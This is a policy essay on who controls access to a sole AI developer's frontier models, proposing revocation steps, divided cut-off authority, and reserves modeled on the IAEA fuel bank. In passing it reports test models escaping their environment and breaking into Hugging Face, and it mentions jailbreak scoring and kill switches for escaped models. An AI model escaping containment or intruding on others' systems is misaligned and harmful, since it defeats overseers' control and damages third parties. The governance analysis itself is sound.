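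A trusted-partner scheme would have helped the organisations on the list, but whoever controls such a list can also remove them from it. Organisations outside the scheme might not know how to join. The administration didn't reveal how it chose the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June, and OpenAI's Sam Altman complained about "the government picking the customers". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government still hadn't published its framework for new models by 13 October.

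China presented itself as the dependable alternative. On 17 June, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all countries to join a new AI cooperation organisation. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) contrasts American subscriptions with Chinese models that anyone can download for little or no money. The formal offer, however, covered cooperation and training, and the free models come from Chinese companies. Fortune (2026) reports that by July, 29 countries had signed the agreement to set up the organisation, and President Xi Jinping had promised 30 countries access to a weather-warning system.

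The downloadable models were good enough to make the offer attractive. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 ranked third on one index of AI performance, behind two Claude models, and cost much less to run than the leading American models. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a downloaded copy, but a country may still come to depend on the equipment that runs it. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, warned in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that poorer countries could end up relying on Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems.

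A government that lost access to the sole developer's models would have only older or smaller ones to use, unless it broke the ban or bought from someone who had. Every cut-off that looked arbitrary would increase the temptation to break the ban or buy from a violator, both for that government and for the other members.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the think tank RUSI, focuses more on how officials make such decisions. Its author, Louise Marie Hurel, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, but objects that a "narrow few" increasingly decide who gets access, on terms that outsiders can't see. She asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access. The government never published its order in the June case, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time. Hurel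 contrasts this with the European Union's AI Office, whose powers to demand access to models are set out in law.

In *Access is Not Safety*, a commentary from Uppsala University, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe how Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to European bodies on 2 June and the US government shut them out ten days later. They argue that even dependable access wouldn't make Europe safe, because it gives Europe no say in how a developer trains, tests and supervises its models. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even a European customer with a contract that guaranteed access would have had no influence over the precautions for that test.

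Like Abecassis and colleagues, they want mid-sized countries to build frontier models together, which a treaty allowing only one developer would forbid. Their argument still applies, but countries would have to exert influence within the one organisation, by voting on its safety policy and helping to choose its evaluators. A member with 0.03% of the votes would have about as little influence as a customer, so small states would need a guaranteed role in at least one of these decisions.

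### A procedure for taking access away

The June order had hardly any steps between full access and none. A sole developer needs more, and should publish them before anybody has broken a rule:

| Step | Example | What the user loses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Staff at a firm share one login | Nothing, if the firm fixes it within 14 days | The developer's staff |
| Narrowing | A security team keeps testing systems outside its permission | The misused function, for up to 30 days | The developer's staff, with written reasons |
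| Emergency suspension | A thief is using a vetted account | The function or account, immediately | The officer on duty, for up to 72 hours |
| Revocation | A firm knowingly resells vetted access | All vetted access, for a fixed period | An independent panel, after a hearing |
| Suspension of a state | A government trains a banned model in secret | Government accounts and vetted functions | The members, after the panel finds a breach |

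The 14 days' notice gives honest users time to correct a mistake or move their work elsewhere. A dishonest user can use that time to finish the misuse, so the developer should watch the account more closely until the notice period ends and suspend it if the danger becomes immediate.

An emergency suspension has to come before the hearing, which makes it the easiest step to abuse. It should therefore end automatically after 72 hours unless the panel extends it. The developer would bear the burden of proof and have to meet it within that time. If the evidence is secret, a lawyer with security clearance could examine it on the user's behalf. For functions that could help someone make a pathogen, the panel should be able to keep the suspension in place until it finishes its review, because restoring access by mistake could cause irreversible harm.

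Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks could help match the response to the danger. It scores each method on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. Amazon's method would score low on breadth, and low on added ability because weaker models could do the same thing. However, Anthropic and its partners are writing the scale and have an interest in low scores, so a sole developer should leave the scoring to its independent panel.

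On the evening of 12 June, the duty officer could have used this procedure to block all Fable 5 users from searching for software flaws. This would have addressed the danger better than a nationality rule, since an American criminal could use Amazon's method as easily as a foreign spy. The panel would then have had three days to compare Fable 5 with other models. Programmers would have lost one function over a weekend, while other users could have continued as usual.

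A separate appeal body should hear challenges to revocations and to the suspension of states. Its judges would need long, fixed terms and no chance of reappointment, so they would gain nothing by pleasing the developer or a large member. It should decide within about ten days and be able to order compensation. Otherwise, a user who won would still bear the cost of the interruption, and the developer would lose little by being careless.

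Hospitals and similar services should keep working while a state's access is restricted for breaking the treaty. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. The developer could keep serving the essential services that each state had named in advance, and keep honoring people's personal allotments, because patients aren't responsible for their government's breach.

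A suspended government could try to use this exception to run military work through a hospital's account. If a fifth of a state's quota were reserved for essential services, the state of 400,000 people in the earlier example could still run nearly 12,000 coding agents. During a suspension, the developer should therefore limit each service to its usual amount of use and the functions it needs, such as reading scans and translating for patients. Services would lose access to large teams of agents and security testing. The hospital would temporarily need another way to defend its systems, perhaps a vetted team from a neighbouring country.

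### Who should hold the switch

Every possible holder could abuse the power to cut off access:

| Holder | Main advantage | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|
| The state that hosts the computers | Can cut the power if the developer's staff can't or won't act | Uses access as a weapon in a trade dispute or a war |
| The developer's director | Acts quickly and understands the system | Punishes critics, or overlooks misuse by a major customer |
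| A majority of members | Has the strongest claim to speak for the members | Gangs up on an unpopular state and shields its friends |
| An independent panel | Has less to gain from either outcome | Gives way to pressure from its members' home governments |
| Any one member | Can act even if the others have been deceived | Holds everybody's service hostage |

Dividing the power helps, but the right division depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose there are three officers. Each has a 10% chance of agreeing to a cut-off that isn't justified, and a 20% chance of failing to act in a real emergency. If their mistakes are independent, the results are:

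| Who must agree | Unjustified cut-off goes ahead | Real emergency goes unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% |

No single rule does well at both enforcing the limits and keeping access dependable. A short pause in access does limited harm, so any one officer should be able to start it. Extending the pause does more harm and is less urgent, so it should require the approval of two of the three members of a separate panel. Suspending a state should be harder still, requiring a finding by the panel and then a large majority vote of member states. Officers from allied countries would tend to make the same mistakes, so the developer should choose officers from countries that often disagree.

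The kill switches in Forethought's plan, which the leaders of all nine founding countries could use, are meant to stop a model that has escaped control, so a single leader should be enough to trigger one. The treaty could discourage abuse by making each switch stop the whole service, including in the country of the leader who uses it. A leader who used it to punish a rival would also disrupt hospitals at home and have to explain that to voters.

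The host state is the hardest to restrain because the machines are on its territory. The treaty could forbid it from giving the developer orders, and the developer could promise to resist them. Microsoft has made such a promise in Europe, saying it would go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud operations. But Anthropic had to comply with the June order within hours, and a court challenge might have taken months.

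Spreading the computers over several countries is better protection. With five equal sites, a hostile host could stop only a fifth of the service. If the developer cut essential services last, hospitals might not notice. But thieves would have five places where they could try to steal the weights.

### The nuclear fuel bank as a precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already runs a supply guarantee for a dangerous technology. Most nuclear power stations use *low-enriched uranium*, which contains more of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does, but less than 20%. The machines that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it further for a bomb. A country that fears losing its foreign supply therefore has a legitimate reason to build machines that will alarm its neighbours.

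In response, the agency set up a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which it owns and keeps at a plant in Kazakhstan. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, this is typically enough to fill the core of one large reactor or to refuel it three times. It could power a big city for about three years. The reserve opened in October 2019 and was full by December. Donors, including the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, pledged $150 million to cover its costs until 2036.

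A country that draws on the bank receives uranium that is already enriched, so it can have it made into fuel without handling enrichment machines or learning how to build them. API access separates use from production in a similar way, because a ministry can use a model's answers without being able to train a model.

The bank releases uranium to a state only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted the state's supply and it can't get uranium from the market or by any other means. The state must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check that it isn't diverting nuclear material, and the agency's board must not be considering any safeguards issue concerning it.

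A sole developer could usefully copy the fixed conditions, since they let a state see in advance whether it qualifies. But the last condition makes a state ineligible while the board is still considering an issue, so the state's opponents could block a request by raising a weak complaint at the right moment. A guarantee of AI access should lapse only after an independent panel has found a breach.

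The bank's small size shows what kind of crisis it is for. If the world's 440 or so reactors each used about 30 tonnes a year, it would keep all of them running for

90 / (440 × 30) × 365 ≈ 2.5 days

The uranium bank could supply a country cut off by a political dispute, but it could not cover a worldwide shortage. It also remains untested. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* quotes the plant's operator as saying nobody had asked for the uranium. The bank's existence may discourage suppliers from cutting anyone off, or the market may have worked well enough without it.

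The comparison fails in several respects, mainly because uranium can be stored. A reactor normally has months of fuel in its core when a supplier stops delivering, so it can wait for a new shipment. The first delivery to the bank took more than four weeks to reach Kazakhstan from France. API users have no reserve, so an interruption stops their service at the next request, and the developer cannot store computing time for them.

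The nuclear guarantee also requires its members to give up less. The IAEA makes clear that states using the bank keep the right to build their own enrichment plants. Several suppliers also compete to sell them fuel, other reserves exist in Russia and the United States, and Britain offers its own supply guarantee. Members of a sole developer couldn't build a substitute or turn to another supplier, so they would need a considerably stronger promise.

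The closest equivalent would be a reserve of chips that are ready to run. An independent body could operate them at a site in a different country from the main ones, with an older model already loaded. In the earlier example, the largest state had a quota of 845,000 chip-hours a day. Maintaining a fifth of that for essential services would take 169,000 chip-hours a day, or about 1.7% of the developer's capacity. In normal times, the chips could do work that can be interrupted at any time, such as digitising archives.

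The reserve would need its own copy of the older model's weights, creating another place they could be stolen from. It would also be useless if the officials who ordered the cut-off also controlled it. The treaty should therefore require the reserve to serve any eligible state automatically, without the developer's permission.

A state can still keep some AI capacity in reserve. Hospitals can run smaller models, below the training limit, on their own computers and keep reading X-rays when the network service stops. The sealed machines used for in-country hosting might do the same for larger models. A guaranteed notice period also serves as a reserve. If the developer must continue essential services for 90 days after it suspends a state's access, that state has time to negotiate or make other arrangements, roughly as a reactor operator with a fuel stockpile does.

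HSF Kramer advises businesses to plan for the sudden loss of AI tools they depend on, and member states should do the same. Because an untested plan may not work, each essential service could switch to its backup for an hour once a year, at a quiet time and with the main service ready to resume. A hospital that found its local model couldn't read its scans would have a year to fix the problem before the next test.
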